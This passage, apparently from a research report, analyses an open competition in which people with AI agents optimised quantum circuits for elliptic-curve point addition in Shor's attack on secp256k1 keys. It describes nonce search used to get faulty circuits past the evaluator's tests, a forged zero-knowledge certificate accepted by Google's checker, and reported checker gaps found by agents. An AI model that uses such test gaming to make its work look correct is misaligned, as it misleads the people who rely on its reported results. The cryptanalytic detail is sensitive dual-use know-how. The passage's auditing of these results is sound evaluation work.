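In the first stage, contestants tightened the older Kaliski inversion and reached about 2,002 qubits. In the second, they switched to record-and-replay division and reached 1,168. They got stuck there because the circuit held the coordinates of the known point in qubits even during division, and those coordinates had become one of the main contributors to the peak qubit count.

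The third stage started with a rewrite based on TrailMix, an open collection of circuits from Trail of Bits. The first version used 1,167 qubits, only one fewer than before. But it loaded the known point only for the short additions and subtractions that needed it, which removed the obstacle to further reductions.

The rewrite also used a faster version of Euclid's algorithm called Jump-2. In Schrottenloher's version, each step halves a number once, and if the result is still even, the next step only halves it again. Jump-2 does both halvings in one step, so the circuit needs 261 steps instead of about 400, although it has to record a third yes-or-no decision at each step, namely whether it halved twice.

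Three decisions have eight possible combinations, but only five can happen. A subtraction always follows a swap, which excludes two combinations. The circuit halves only once when the result is odd, and an odd result always leads to a subtraction, which excludes a third. Three steps in a row therefore have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible records. Seven qubits can represent 128 different records, so they can store three steps that would otherwise need nine qubits.

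With this encoding, the whole log takes 609 qubits, compared with 783 without it and about 667 in Schrottenloher's design. The pair of numbers in the replay takes another 512, for a total of 1,121, which leaves only 30 of the circuit's 1,151 qubits for everything else.

Contestants also saved gates when squaring the slope of the line, a step in point addition. The usual method multiplies every bit of the slope by every other bit, which takes 32,640 products for 256 bits. Splitting the slope into two halves and using an old shortcut, Karatsuba multiplication, reduces this to 24,512.

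Some participants tried only to reduce the number of qubits. They started from another TrailMix design, which used 1,050 qubits and no record-and-replay division. Better scheduling cut the count to 980 and then 947. The next big drop, to 851, came from implementing a published idea for sharing memory. In Euclid's algorithm, some numbers shrink while others grow, so one of each can share a register, with a boundary between them that moves as the calculation proceeds.

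Saving qubits this way takes far more gates. Going from 947 to 851 qubits raised the gate count from 62 million to 464 million. By the cutoff, the circuit with the fewest qubits had 825 qubits and 489 million gates, so its Q×T score was about 270 times the best (lowest) score. A later submission reached 813 qubits, which Long and colleagues note is 22 fewer than the 835-qubit design that specialists had published in July.

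The two families of circuits have little in common, and few designs lie between them. A hybrid might fill the gap, but so far nobody has found one. Near the best score, saving qubits takes few extra gates, and going from 1,158 to 1,151 qubits added fewer than 7,000. Among the circuits with the fewest qubits, going from 828 to 826 added 31 million gates.

### What 400 accepted changes did

Long and colleagues sorted 400 accepted changes, made on or before 18 July, by main purpose. They compared the code before and after each change because contestants' descriptions were often misleading.

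| Main purpose of the change | Number |
|---|---|
| Removing redundant work | 244 |
| Reusing storage or freeing it sooner | 50 |
| Clearing scratch qubits by measurement | 22 |
| Skipping work that depends on values known in advance | 19 |
| Searching for a more favourable set of tests | 19 |
| Replacing an operation with a cheaper one | 14 |
| Merging neighbouring operations | 12 |
| Processing several bits or steps as a block | 8 |
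| Storing the log more compactly | 7 |
| Substituting a new algorithm | 2 |
| No material change | 3 |

Most accepted changes were small. Of the 244 that removed redundant work, 149 narrowed a comparison or calculation to the bits that could affect the result. For example, if a number has shrunk to 100 bits, the circuit doesn't need to subtract all 256. Another 21 deleted gates that had no effect, such as two identical flips in a row. Some of the rest removed work that is occasionally needed, so they make the circuit wrong on a few inputs.

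Agents do this kind of work well because each change is easy to state and quick to test, and the circuit has thousands of places to try it. Specialists could do the same work, but few would want to spend eight weeks on it.

Only two of the 400 changes substituted a new algorithm and only seven improved the storage of the log, but Long and colleagues associate several of the rare structural changes, including Jump-2, with unusually large drops in the score.

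The qubit half of the score counts only the peak number in use, so saving qubits elsewhere in the circuit doesn't improve it. Saving qubits at the peak helps only until another moment becomes the peak. Tidying could reduce the peak of Kaliski inversion by only a limited amount, because the method has to hold more at once than record-and-replay division does.

The first version of a new design is also usually wasteful, so contestants can improve it with small tricks they already know. Part of the gain that follows a structural change therefore comes from the many small changes made afterward. For example, the 1,167-qubit rewrite looked like an improvement of less than 0.1 percent on its first day.

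The small changes eventually run out. Vuk Digital, a participant, describes three thorough but failed attempts to improve a circuit that scored about 1.74 billion. Adjusting one setting lowered the score by 0.4 percent but, by the participant's own measure, made it more than twice as hard to find a version that passed the evaluator's tests. The leading teams' public notes describe similarly small gains, including a reduction of 22 gates in a circuit with more than a million.

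Long and colleagues found that the person who ended a plateau was often not the one who had made the previous advance, and was sometimes a newcomer. This is a good argument for open competition, because people who have spent weeks on one design, and their agents, tend to keep refining it.

### The ping-pong variant

After the cutoff, a contestant submitted a circuit that used a new way of dividing. Long and colleagues consider this the clearest case of agents helping to develop a structural advance. The circuit used 1,321 qubits and 952,707 gates, for a score of 1.259 billion, and was the first reported circuit for this task with fewer than a million gates.

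Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*. Earlier versions of record-and-replay division repeatedly compare two numbers and swap them if they're in the wrong order. On an ordinary computer this takes almost no time. A quantum circuit has to work through the bits of both numbers to compare them, use more gates for a swap that may or may not happen, and later clear the qubit that held the result of the comparison.

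The ping-pong variant updates the two numbers alternately, starting with the second, which gives the method its name. It never compares their sizes or swaps them. Both numbers are always odd. In each round, the circuit checks whether they leave the same remainder when divided by 4. If they do, it adds the other number to the one it is updating. If they don't, it subtracts the other number. In both cases, it then halves the result.

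An odd number leaves a remainder of either 1 or 3 when divided by 4. When two odd numbers have the same remainder, their sum is divisible by 2 but not by 4. When their remainders differ, the same is true of their difference. Halving that sum or difference therefore always gives another odd number, and the next round can proceed in the same way. To choose between adding and subtracting, the circuit needs to check only the second bit from the right in each number.

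The table below shows this method dividing 1 by 3 modulo 7, the same example used for the original method. It starts from the same two pairs, and halving modulo 7 still means multiplying by 4.

| Update | Recording | Replaying, modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (7, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Second number: add, halve | (7, 5) | (0, 4) |
| First number: subtract, halve | (1, 5) | (5, 4) |
| Second number: add, halve | (1, 3) | (5, 1) |
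| First number: subtract, halve | (−1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Second number: add, halve | (−1, 1) | (2, 5) |

In the first round, 7 and 3 both leave a remainder of 3, so the circuit adds them and halves 10 to get 5. In the second round, 7 and 5 leave different remainders, so it subtracts 5 from 7 and halves 2 to get 1. The recording ends when both numbers are 1 or −1. As in the original method, the partner of 1 in the replay pair is the answer, which is again 5. The partner of −1 is 2, which equals −5 modulo 7. After correcting the sign, the circuit has two copies of the answer and can use one to clear the other.

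If the divisor is even, the circuit first subtracts the prime from it, which makes it odd without changing its remainder. To undo a round, the circuit doubles the updated number and then reverses the addition or subtraction, so it only has to store one bit per round.

The drawback is that the numbers shrink more slowly. The circuit runs 704 rounds and needs one qubit for each, compared with 609 for the Jump-2 log. Overall, the variant used 171 (15 percent) more qubits than the circuit it was based on, but 26 percent fewer gates. The score is the product of the two counts, so it fell by about 15 percent.

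Simpler decisions also reduce the number of gates the replay needs. When the replay runs in reverse to multiply, each round doubles a number and then adds or subtracts another. Either operation can push the result outside the range of valid remainders, and a circuit would normally correct the result after each one. The new circuit performs both operations before making a single correction, which reduces one round of the replay from 446 gates to 393.

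The submission also changed how the circuit squares the slope, so the new way of dividing might not account for the whole gain. Long and colleagues tested this by replacing only the division, which removed about 340,000 gates. The division therefore seems to account for most of the improvement.

Programmers already knew how to run Euclid's algorithm by looking only at the lowest bits, and record-and-replay division wasn't new either. The contestant and the agents combined the two methods and added the fixed order of updates and the single bit per round.

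It's less clear how much of the idea came from an agent. Long and colleagues say it came out of an "agent-mediated workflow", but warn that this label does not mean an agent invented anything by itself. A person may have suggested looking at the older algorithms, or may only have told an agent to keep searching. Either way, agents took part in making a structural change, not just in refining someone else's.

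### Results from outside the competition

Outside the competition, Gamble and Roetteler (2026), of the quantum computing company IonQ, started from Schrottenloher's design and produced a circuit for the whole attack with about 1,450 qubits and 40 million gates. The competition's entries cover only a single point addition, but the contestants later adapted the ping-pong circuit to the table lookups that the full attack uses and repaired some of its errors. That version needs 1,419 qubits and 1.356 million gates for each addition, or about 38 million gates for 28 additions. The two IonQ specialists had therefore come within about 5 percent of the contestants' gate count.

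The lowest score reported so far also comes from outside the leaderboard. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, the company doubleAI says its AI system, WarpSpeed, designed a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 gates. That gives a score of 1.197 billion, about 5 percent below the ping-pong circuit's. At the time of the announcement, the best score on the leaderboard was 1.49 billion, and the median improvement over the previous month had been about 0.05 percent.

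The company says its agents worked on three versions of the problem at once. One required an exactly correct circuit, and the other two allowed errors, one within stricter limits than the other. Later runs on each version could use results that had proved useful in tests on the others.

This is a company's account of its own product, and outsiders can't inspect the circuit. Publishing it on ECDSA.Fail would have made the design available to everyone, so doubleAI kept it private and released a zero-knowledge proof instead, as Google had done.

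## Are the reported improvements real?

The savings are mostly real, though smaller than the leaderboard suggests. The best competition circuit at the July cutoff scored half as much as Google's, but it solves a slightly easier problem and fails on about one input in 520. After contestants adapted it to the table lookups that the full attack needs, its score was about 40 percent below Google's. Nobody has proved that any of these circuits works on every input. WarpSpeed's circuit has the lowest score, but outsiders can't inspect it.

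### What the evaluator checks

On every test input, the evaluator checks that the circuit gives the right sum, clears its scratch qubits and leaves no stray minus signs (leftover phase). A correct sum would be enough for an ordinary program, but Shor's algorithm relies on interference between branches. If a scratch qubit still holds information about which pair (u, v) a branch came from, the branches don't interfere and the pattern that reveals the key disappears. Stray minus signs make branches cancel when they should add up.

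A circuit can get the sum right and still fail in this way. Points on secp256k1 come in groups of three with the same y-coordinate, so the line through two points in a group has slope zero. In their follow-up paper on the arithmetic, Long and colleagues had two versions of the ping-pong circuit add such points. The coordinates were correct every time, but roughly half of the simulated runs left behind a minus sign.

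The evaluator tests each circuit on 9,024 of roughly 2⁵¹² possible pairs of points. If a circuit passed a random set of that size at the first attempt, its error rate would probably be below 0.03 percent. But contestants had unlimited attempts, so passing is much weaker evidence of a low error rate than a first-attempt pass would be.

### How a faulty circuit can pass

The test inputs depend on the circuit's hash, so a contestant can get a new set by changing the circuit without changing what it computes.

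The competition's code makes this easy. Each circuit ends with 96 operations arranged in 48 pairs. Each pair flips one of two qubits and then flips it back, so the operations have no overall effect. Choosing between the two qubits 48 times gives 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) versions of the same circuit. These versions have the same qubit and gate counts but are tested on different inputs. Together, the 48 choices encode a number called a nonce. Nonce search means trying one nonce after another until a slightly faulty circuit happens to be tested only on inputs it handles correctly.

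If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests is (1 − ε)⁹⁰²⁴, which falls very quickly as ε rises.

| Error rate | Chance of passing | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the limit in Google's proof) | about 2⁻¹³¹ | about 2¹³¹ |
| 0.192% (best circuit at the cutoff) | about 3 in 100 million | about 34 million |
| 0.039% (ping-pong circuit) | about 3 in 100 | about 34 |

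Trying 34 million versions is manageable, especially since a program can abandon a version at its first error, which comes after about 520 tests on average. But at an error rate of 0.37 percent, only about one of the 280 trillion versions would pass, so nonce search can hide only low error rates.

Long and colleagues describe the practice openly in their paper on the competition. Of the 400 changes they classified, 19 only replaced the nonce. About half of the changes they audited combined a new nonce with a real change to the circuit. This combination is expected because any real change also alters the hash, and a circuit with a few errors then needs a new search.

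Nonce search can also make the gate count look lower, because the count is an average over the tests and some inputs trigger fewer gates. The effect seems tiny for the ping-pong circuit, which officially averaged 952,707 gates and averaged 952,714 on 16,384 inputs unrelated to its hash.

Contestants do not appear to have lowered their scores mainly by accepting more errors, which would be a more serious problem. Long and colleagues ran 42 accepted submissions on the same 50,000 random inputs and divided each score by the fraction of correct answers. The adjusted scores fell almost exactly as fast as the official ones. For the best circuit at the cutoff, the adjustment raises the score only from 1.496 billion to 1.499 billion.

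Errors matter more in a full attack, which uses 28 additions, so an error rate of 0.192 percent per addition adds up to about 5 percent. Suppose a change lowers the score by 0.4 percent but raises the error rate from 0.17 to 0.19 percent. Over 28 additions, the extra errors add more than 0.5 percent to the expected work, so the attack takes slightly more work overall even though the leaderboard shows an improvement. When Long and colleagues made a rough adjustment of this kind, some of the reported gains shrank or reversed, but the large drops in the score remained.

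Removing some errors also takes little extra computation. Allowing 261 steps of Euclid's algorithm instead of 258 cut the number of inputs that run out of steps from 284 per million to 29 per million.

### Is the comparison with Google's circuit fair?

The comparison isn't exact, because the competition made the task easier. Contestants had to add a point held in qubits to a point whose coordinates were known in advance. That suits the simple form of Shor's algorithm, which processes u and v one bit at a time, so the next point is always known. With windowing, the bits that select each point from the table are in superposition, so different branches add different points, and any shortcut that relies on knowing the coordinates stops working.

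Long and colleagues therefore adapted the best circuit at the cutoff. The adapted circuit loads the selected point from the table three times, just before each stage that needs it, and clears it before the division begins, so the point's 512 bits don't add to the peak number of qubits.

The adapted circuit needs 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, which is 11 more qubits and about 30 percent more gates than the original. On the same 100,000 random inputs, the adapted circuit failed 0.191 percent of the time and the original 0.192 percent. The original alone failed on 30 inputs and the adapted circuit alone on 29, so there is no sign that the table lookups added errors.

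Google's figures for one addition leave out the lookups, so a fair comparison has to add 16 qubits and about 197,000 gates. This gives at most 1,191 qubits and 2.90 million gates for Google's lower-qubit circuit, and 1,441 qubits and 2.30 million gates for its lower-gate circuit. The adapted circuit needs fewer qubits and gates than either. Its score is 1.96 billion, 41 percent below the better of Google's two scores, 3.31 billion.

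This still compares a measured circuit with published ceilings. Google's actual counts could be lower, although Google would have had little reason to set the ceilings far above them. Gidney and Khattar, who know the withheld circuits, reviewed drafts of the competition paper. They could have warned its authors if the comparison was badly misleading, but they may not have been free to share the actual counts.

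The error rates may also differ. Google's proof shows only that its circuits fail on less than 1 percent of inputs. Schrottenloher reports an error rate of at most about 0.01 percent for his circuit, roughly a twentieth of the rate for the best circuit at the cutoff. His evidence for that figure is limited, because his 10,000 successful random tests alone support an upper limit closer to 0.03 percent, and his simulation replaced some blocks of the circuit with ordinary functions. A contestant would have to give up some of the improvement to match his error rate.

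### Tests on fresh inputs

In the follow-up paper, Long and colleagues tested three circuits on 100,000 new inputs. They generated the inputs only after freezing the circuits' code and the analysis, so a contestant couldn't have tuned a circuit to these tests. All three circuits used table lookups, and the inputs covered nine tables.

The first circuit was the best one at the cutoff, and it uses the Jump-2 version of Euclid's algorithm. The second was the later ping-pong circuit. The third was a ping-pong circuit with a larger safety margin, which allows extra rounds and keeps more bits in its calculations. The team later repaired some known faults in the ping-pong circuit and tested that version on a separate set of 100,000 inputs.

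| One addition, with table lookups | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Q×T score | Failures in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | at most 1,191 | at most 2.90 million | 3.45 billion | not public |
| Google, fewest gates | at most 1,441 | at most 2.30 million | 3.31 billion | not public |
| Jump-2 | 1,162 | 1.52 million | 1.77 billion | 215 |
| Ping-pong, original | 1,338 | 1.13 million | 1.51 billion | 39 |
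| Ping-pong, cautious | 1,392 | 1.25 million | 1.74 billion | 0 |
| Ping-pong, repaired | 1,419 | 1.36 million | 1.93 billion | 0 |

The Jump-2 circuit has fewer gates here than the 1.68 million given above because the team found a way to clear the table lookups with about 161,000 fewer gates. The circuit now measures the qubits that hold the selected point and then corrects the signs, instead of running the lookups backwards.

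The ping-pong circuit has a lower (better) score than the Jump-2 circuit and makes less than a fifth as many errors. This is good evidence that the new way of dividing is a real improvement, because cutting corners could also have lowered the score but would normally have caused more errors.

The ablations, in which the team changed one part of a circuit at a time, support this. Changing how the circuit squares the slope saves only about 8,000 gates, compared with about 340,000 for the new division. In a breakdown by stage, 58 percent of the net saving comes from simpler updates in the recording stage and 37 percent from simpler arithmetic in the replay, which is where a method without comparisons or swaps should need fewer gates.

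The team built the cautious version using another 16,384 inputs, on which the original ping-pong circuit failed 10 times. Adding 32 rounds reduced the failures to 4, and keeping 16 more bits of the shrinking numbers reduced them to 1. The last failure, a stray minus sign, disappeared when the circuit compared 40 bits of two numbers instead of 19. Together, the changes added 54 qubits and 11 percent more gates. With no failures in the 100,000 fresh tests, the true error rate on random inputs of this kind is probably below 0.003 percent. Even this version scores 47 percent below Google's better circuit, so errors can't explain most of the improvement.

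### Inputs that still fail

Random tests often miss rare failures that follow a pattern. Long and colleagues also looked for inputs likely to cause failures, and found some on which even the repaired circuit fails.

The repaired circuit allows 768 rounds for each division. Ten million random divisors needed about 622 rounds on average, and none needed more than 768. But dividing by 3 takes 1,135 rounds. The circuit divides by 3 whenever the x-coordinates of the two points differ by 3, which almost never happens with random points but is easy to arrange on purpose. The team tried six pairs of points chosen to force slow divisions, and the circuit gave the wrong answer in all 48 simulated runs.

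A circuit could avoid this by allowing enough rounds for every divisor. The team proved that the exact method always finishes within 197,376 rounds, but that is far too many for a practical circuit. The true maximum may be much lower, but until somebody proves a lower limit, the choice of 768 rounds rests on sampling.

A few bad inputs do little harm if they make up a tiny part of the superposition. The failure rate on random inputs doesn't directly show how large that part is, because the points in an attack aren't random. After the first table lookup, for example, the superposition contains only 65,536 points, and one of them is the curve's zero point, which the usual addition formula can't handle. About one branch in 65,000 therefore goes wrong at the next addition. That loss is small enough to ignore, but a random test would almost never include this case.

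The evidence is weaker for the circuits with the fewest qubits. In the competition paper, Long and colleagues say contestants chose some of the bit widths in the 825-qubit circuit by checking which ones passed the evaluator's tests. They report no error rate for it on independent inputs. The same goes for the later 813-qubit circuit, so its 22-qubit lead over the specialists' 835-qubit design may depend partly on how many errors it makes.

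### How Trail of Bits forged a proof

Anyone can download a competition circuit and test it on new inputs. When a circuit is withheld and only a zero-knowledge proof is published, outsiders can't test it, so their confidence in it depends on the program that produced the proof. Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits showed that Google's program was unsound.

The company produced a false certificate for a point addition with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original checker accepted it. The circuit used almost 6 million Toffoli gates and could not have run on a quantum computer.

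Two kinds of software fault made this possible. Google's developers had switched off some safety checks on the input, presumably because each check adds to the computation needed to produce a proof, so malformed instructions could run normally without being counted. The program also failed to enforce a basic rule of quantum computing, that no operation may erase information. By breaking that rule, the forged circuit could clear its scratch qubits without the operations this normally requires.

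Neither fault made the reported qubit count too low. The first complete forgery needed 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's lower-qubit circuit, so to beat it Keegan Ryan had to find a way to divide using fewer qubits. His task was easier than a real circuit designer's because his method didn't have to be reversible.

Ryan could have claimed any gate count. A count of zero Toffoli gates would have made any specialist suspicious, since point addition requires them or something equivalent. But a certificate for 1.9 million gates would have looked like a modest, believable improvement on Google's result, and nobody could have told from the certificate that it was false.

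Trail of Bits says the faults, which Google has since fixed, don't affect Google's scientific claims. Anyone can run Schrottenloher's published circuit, so it now supports those claims better than the certificate does.

### WarpSpeed's circuit

WarpSpeed's circuit, with a claimed 1,205 qubits and 993,181 gates, also rests on a certificate, because doubleAI kept the design private.

If the proof is sound, a circuit with those counts exists and passed a set of tests. Outsiders can't measure how often it fails on other inputs, see which shortcuts it uses or look for inputs that break it. The company says an approximately correct circuit is enough, which is true for Shor's algorithm, but Quantum Zeitgeist gives no error rate. If the circuit makes very few errors, it clearly improves on the ping-pong circuit, but an error rate several times higher could, over 28 additions, erase much of its 5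 percent lead.

WarpSpeed's claim to be 2.5 times as efficient as Google also needs adjusting. It compares a score on the competition's task, which excludes table lookups, with Google's figures. Lookups added 17 qubits and about 175,000 gates to the ping-pong circuit. If they added the same to WarpSpeed's circuit, it would still be about 2.3 times as efficient as Google's.

The company also says its gain was about 300 times the recent median improvement on the leaderboard. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is that large mostly because progress on the leaderboard had slowed.

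According to Quantum Zeitgeist, WarpSpeed's agents also examined the competition's checking programs and found gaps involving cryptography, performance engineering and software security. The article doesn't describe the gaps or report whether any contestant had used them, so it's hard to judge whether they affect any score. Such gaps are plausible given what Trail of Bits found in Google's program. But in the open competition, other people can read a suspicious circuit and run it with a different checker.

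According to the company's announcement, running the circuit forwards and then backwards must also restore every qubit. A circuit that erases information, as the Trail of Bits forgery did, would fail this check. But a circuit can pass it and still compute the wrong sum.

The company could remove much of the doubt without revealing its design. It could first publish the circuit's fingerprint, then let someone else choose a large set of random inputs, and finally prove how many the circuit gets right. Nonce search would no longer help, because the circuit would be fixed before anyone knew the tests.

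## How much compute and expertise did it take, and how much did the agents add?

Nobody knows the total compute and labor that went into the improved circuits. Contestants chose their own tools and budgets, and Long and colleagues report that there is no complete log of their prompts or working hours. The available figures suggest that one person with ordinary hardware could afford to take part. The agents' share of the improvement is also unknown, but comparing the final circuits with Schrottenloher's gives a rough upper limit.

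### People, weeks and submissions

What is public about the main efforts is mostly dates and headcounts.

| Effort | People | Elapsed time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen Labs, before the competition | 2, with agents | one weekend | about 80 percent of Google's result, on an undefined measure |
| Schrottenloher | 1 | two months after Google's announcement | Q×T score of 2.70 billion |
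| ECDSA.Fail, to the July cutoff | more than 100, with agents | eight weeks | 1.496 billion |
| WarpSpeed | 2, with agents | not reported | 1.197 billion, with the circuit withheld |

Elapsed time is a poor guide to the work involved. Schrottenloher could have spent the whole two months on the problem or only a few weeks. Google's effort is just as hard to measure, since Gidney says he moves between projects and can take months to get around to writing up a result. For the weekend figure, Coinlive mentions that Naik used a custom cluster of agents, but not how long he had spent building it. The competition's eight weeks don't include the work behind the 882 earlier changes to the project.

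The 826 submissions logged by the cutoff come to about 14 a day, and the server accepted half of them. That acceptance rate probably overstates how often attempts succeeded, because contestants could run the evaluator at home and had little reason to submit a circuit they knew would lose. Long and colleagues point out that the count leaves out local experiments, abandoned branches, failed builds, private agent sessions and ideas that nobody submitted. We therefore can't tell from it whether an agent failed five times or five thousand times before an accepted change.

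### What the computing cost

Contestants mostly used off-the-shelf language models without training them for the task. The cost of running those models is probably the largest missing figure, since some contestants ran several agents at once for long periods. In Long and colleagues' summary of the contestants' methods, agents stop when they use up a budget of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies usually charge, but the summary doesn't give a typical budget. Even a typical budget wouldn't show what an improvement cost, because nobody has a full count of the failed runs. For example, if each run cost $50 and one in a hundred led to an accepted change, each accepted change would have cost $5,000, but someone who saw only the successful runs would put it at $50.

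Some hardware costs are known. A contestant with a slightly faulty circuit had to find a nonce that let the circuit pass the evaluator, and one participant recorded prices and speeds for this search. About one nonce in 50 million worked. Three rented RTX 3090s, which are gaming graphics cards, could find one in about three hours for roughly $4, at $0.46 per card per hour. The participant had first rented six A100s, which are data-centre cards. Each A100 cost more than three times as much per hour but was only about a quarter faster, because the search consists of long chains of steps that a card has to do in order. A single card on a free cloud service could also find a working nonce in 9 to 12 hours.

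The participant concluded that time was a bigger obstacle than money. While a search ran, other people kept lowering the record, by 0.5 to 1.5 million points an hour in busy periods. A circuit that needed a three-hour search had to start with a lead of 1.5 to 4.5 million points, or others could beat it before it was ready to submit. That lead was only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the score at that stage, but many improvements were smaller than that.

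Other contestants already owned what they needed. *secp256k1 Point-Addition Challenge with Lumbda Attack* describes a private network of machines with graphics cards, including an RTX 3090, an RTX 4090 and an older P40. The main machine had 24 processor cores and 62 gigabytes of memory. This is a lot of equipment for a hobbyist but very little compared with a data centre.

Extra computing power could not have replaced the ideas. Finding the circuit with the fewest Toffoli gates for a given function is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method that works in general. Long and colleagues cite this as a reason to improve circuits step by step, since searching all the possibilities is infeasible. For the same reason, nobody knows how far the current circuits are from the best possible one.

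### What the participants knew

Many of the people named in the competition paper work for blockchain companies and foundations, including StarkWare, Brevis, Theta Labs and the Starknet Foundation. Specialists included Pierre-Luc Dallaire-Demers, who had co-written a study of quantum attacks on elliptic curves, and Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at two Polish universities. Long and colleagues describe the format as open to anyone from experts to enthusiasts with unrelated backgrounds. Most of the other contestants appear in the paper only under their GitHub usernames, so it's impossible to say how many knew anything about quantum computing.

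The paper credits six people, working with their agents, with several of the most important techniques and with getting the competition past its plateaus: Theodore Pender, BitWonka, Naskręcki, Joe Doyle, Matt Zweil and Gajesh Naik. At least two of them, Naskręcki and Doyle, had relevant expertise, while Naik was 18. Doyle works at Trail of Bits, the company whose TrailMix circuits became the basis for the competition's third stage.

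The contestants also drew a lot of expertise from papers and public code. For example, the Lumbda log records a session on 10 and 11 June in which its author and several agents cut their circuit's score from 21.2 billion to 2.37 billion. The largest single step, from 17.0 billion to 3.9 billion, came from switching to the sequence of operations in the leading public circuit. Earlier, the author had taken a method for doubling numbers from Schrottenloher's preprint, which reduced the gate count from 21.9 million to 16.2 million. The agents were fast at translating other people's designs into the author's own programming language.

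Even after that session, the circuit's score was a third higher than the leader's. The log also records that this family of circuits had left some scratch qubits uncleared, which the competition's evaluator doesn't allow.

The same log has a case where somebody needed to understand what a test proved. One shortcut passed the author's automatic check, which ran the circuit on two simulators and confirmed that their outputs matched. Both outputs were wrong, and a separate test on smaller numbers showed that the circuit was returning zero. The author then withdrew some earlier results that had relied on the first check alone. An agent could have caught the error if told to compare the output with the right answer, but somebody had to notice that this comparison was missing.

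The most striking claim that agents can stand in for specialists concerns WarpSpeed. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, the two doubleAI researchers on the project lacked deep expertise in quantum computing and relied on the AI system to do the work. This is plausible, because an agent could learn a lot from the public record by then, but it is the company's own account. The article also doesn't say whether the system started from a public circuit. If it did, it could draw on the work of Schrottenloher and the leading contestants, and the researchers' lack of expertise would matter much less.

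### What it would take to measure uplift

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who use agents with similar people who don't, on the same budget. Testing someone on the same problem both with and without agents doesn't work, because after solving it once they know the answer. A researcher could instead give each person two problems of similar difficulty and randomly choose which one they solve with agents. Another option is to randomly assign half of a large group to use agents.

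Either way, everyone would need the same starting circuit, papers, time and money. People without agents could spend their money on other software or on computing. The researcher would have to log every attempt, including the failures, and test the finished circuits on inputs nobody had seen. The trial would also have to be big, because if a few people make many of the major advances, as in ECDSA.Fail, the result of a small trial could depend on which side happened to get one of them.

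ECDSA.Fail wasn't designed to measure how much the agents added. Contestants picked their own tools, starting circuits, goals and budgets, and decided which results to make public. Nobody assigned a group to work without agents. A skilled programmer may also be more likely to set up a large, well-organised team of agents, so the success of such teams may partly reflect the programmer's skill.

The leaderboard lists the AI model that each contestant declared, but these entries don't allow a fair comparison between models because the circuit was changing the whole time. A model adopted in late July had far less waste left to remove than one used in early June, so its gains would look smaller even if it was the better model. In their follow-up paper, Long and colleagues accept that the record can't isolate an advantage from agents.

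Comparing circuits still gives an upper limit on how much the agents contributed to the final score. With table lookups included, the better of Schrottenloher's two circuits scores 3.01 billion by Long and colleagues' count. The repaired ping-pong circuit, which made no errors in 100,000 tests, scores 1.93 billion, or 36 percent less. The original ping-pong circuit, which makes a few errors, scores 1.51 billion, or 50 percent less. That reduction of 36 to 50 percent combines the effects of the agents, the people directing them, the code they shared and the papers they read after Schrottenloher's. The agents' share can't exceed this total unless Schrottenloher also relied on agents, and there is no sign of that.

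The agents' contribution could be much smaller. The two specialists at IonQ also started from Schrottenloher's design, and their gate count for the full attack was within about 5 percent of the contestants'. If they worked without agents, two experts could have achieved most of the reduction by themselves.

This ceiling applies to the quality of the circuits. Agents may have had a much greater effect on how quickly the improvements arrived or how many people could contribute, but the final score doesn't measure either.

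### Agents, attention or a known answer

Agents are only one possible reason for the rapid progress. Google's announcement also drew attention to the problem and proved that a better circuit existed. Both effects are among Gidney's reasons for expecting such secrets to leak quickly, with or without AI.

Schrottenloher's work is the nearest thing to a human comparison. He knew that a solution existed and matched Google's circuits in two months, apparently without agents, so agents weren't necessary for the reconstruction. But his example is weak evidence of how much agents speed up the work, because he had to find a suitable method and make it work, while the contestants spent most of their time improving a method he had explained to them. He also had unusually relevant experience, and he had no leaderboard to make him keep removing gates once his circuit was good enough to publish. We also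 know about him because he succeeded, and other specialists may have spent two months on the problem and failed.

Knowing that an answer exists can make a problem easier, because it removes the worry that the effort is hopeless. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Knowing that an answer existed probably helped people match Google's result, but it wasn't essential, since Gidney had originally found the better point addition without that knowledge.

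It explains less of what happened next. By 2 June, the leading entry already had a lower score than Google's, on the competition's slightly easier task. Google's proof didn't guarantee that anyone could go lower, yet the best score fell by another 45 percent before the cutoff. Contestants could see from each new record that there was still room for improvement, but they could also read the code, so it's hard to tell how much the records encouraged them and how much they learned from the code.

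WarpSpeed's certificate announced a much better score without revealing the circuit, which might have made it a cleaner test, but the order of events is unclear. Quantum Zeitgeist gives the best leaderboard score at the time of the announcement as 1.49 billion, which would mean that the ping-pong circuit, at 1.259 billion, came later. But Long and colleagues call the ping-pong circuit the first reported with fewer than a million gates. WarpSpeed's is also below a million, so by their account the ping-pong circuit came first. If WarpSpeed's announcement came first, then a large advance again followed a proof that one was possible, as it had with Google and Schrottenloher. That would still be only two cases, and the contestant may already have been working on the idea.

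Attention clearly mattered. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Individual specialists and small teams had produced the earlier circuits, but ECDSA.Fail, which Gidney calls a direct consequence of Google's paper, attracted more than a hundred contestants in eight weeks. With that many people trying different things, it isn't surprising that newcomers sometimes found improvements the leaders had missed.

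The announcement gave newcomers a reason to work on the problem, and agents made it possible for people who had never written reversible arithmetic to contribute. These two effects probably multiplied each other, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the progress. The large number of small improvements is the easiest part to attribute to agents, because few people would make hundreds of tiny changes by hand. A second competition with equal publicity, a new problem and a ban on agents would show how much progress publicity can produce without them.

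## Do agents also recover results that no program can check?

Agents sometimes recover results that no program can check, but much less reliably, and their success depends on how much of the method they already have. Agents given a description of the method and the original data can reproduce most of a paper's numbers, but they usually don't reach the finding when given only a research question and some background. In the circuit competition, agents could score every change with the evaluator. Most research has no such program, and in a laboratory even a person may need days to find out whether a step worked.

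### Hiding the numbers

Google published its circuits' numbers but withheld the method. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the methods and withheld the results. For each of 48 papers in economics and political science, an agent received the original data, a description of the methods and blank copies of the results tables, and had to write programs to fill in the tables. The agent did not see the paper itself or its original code.

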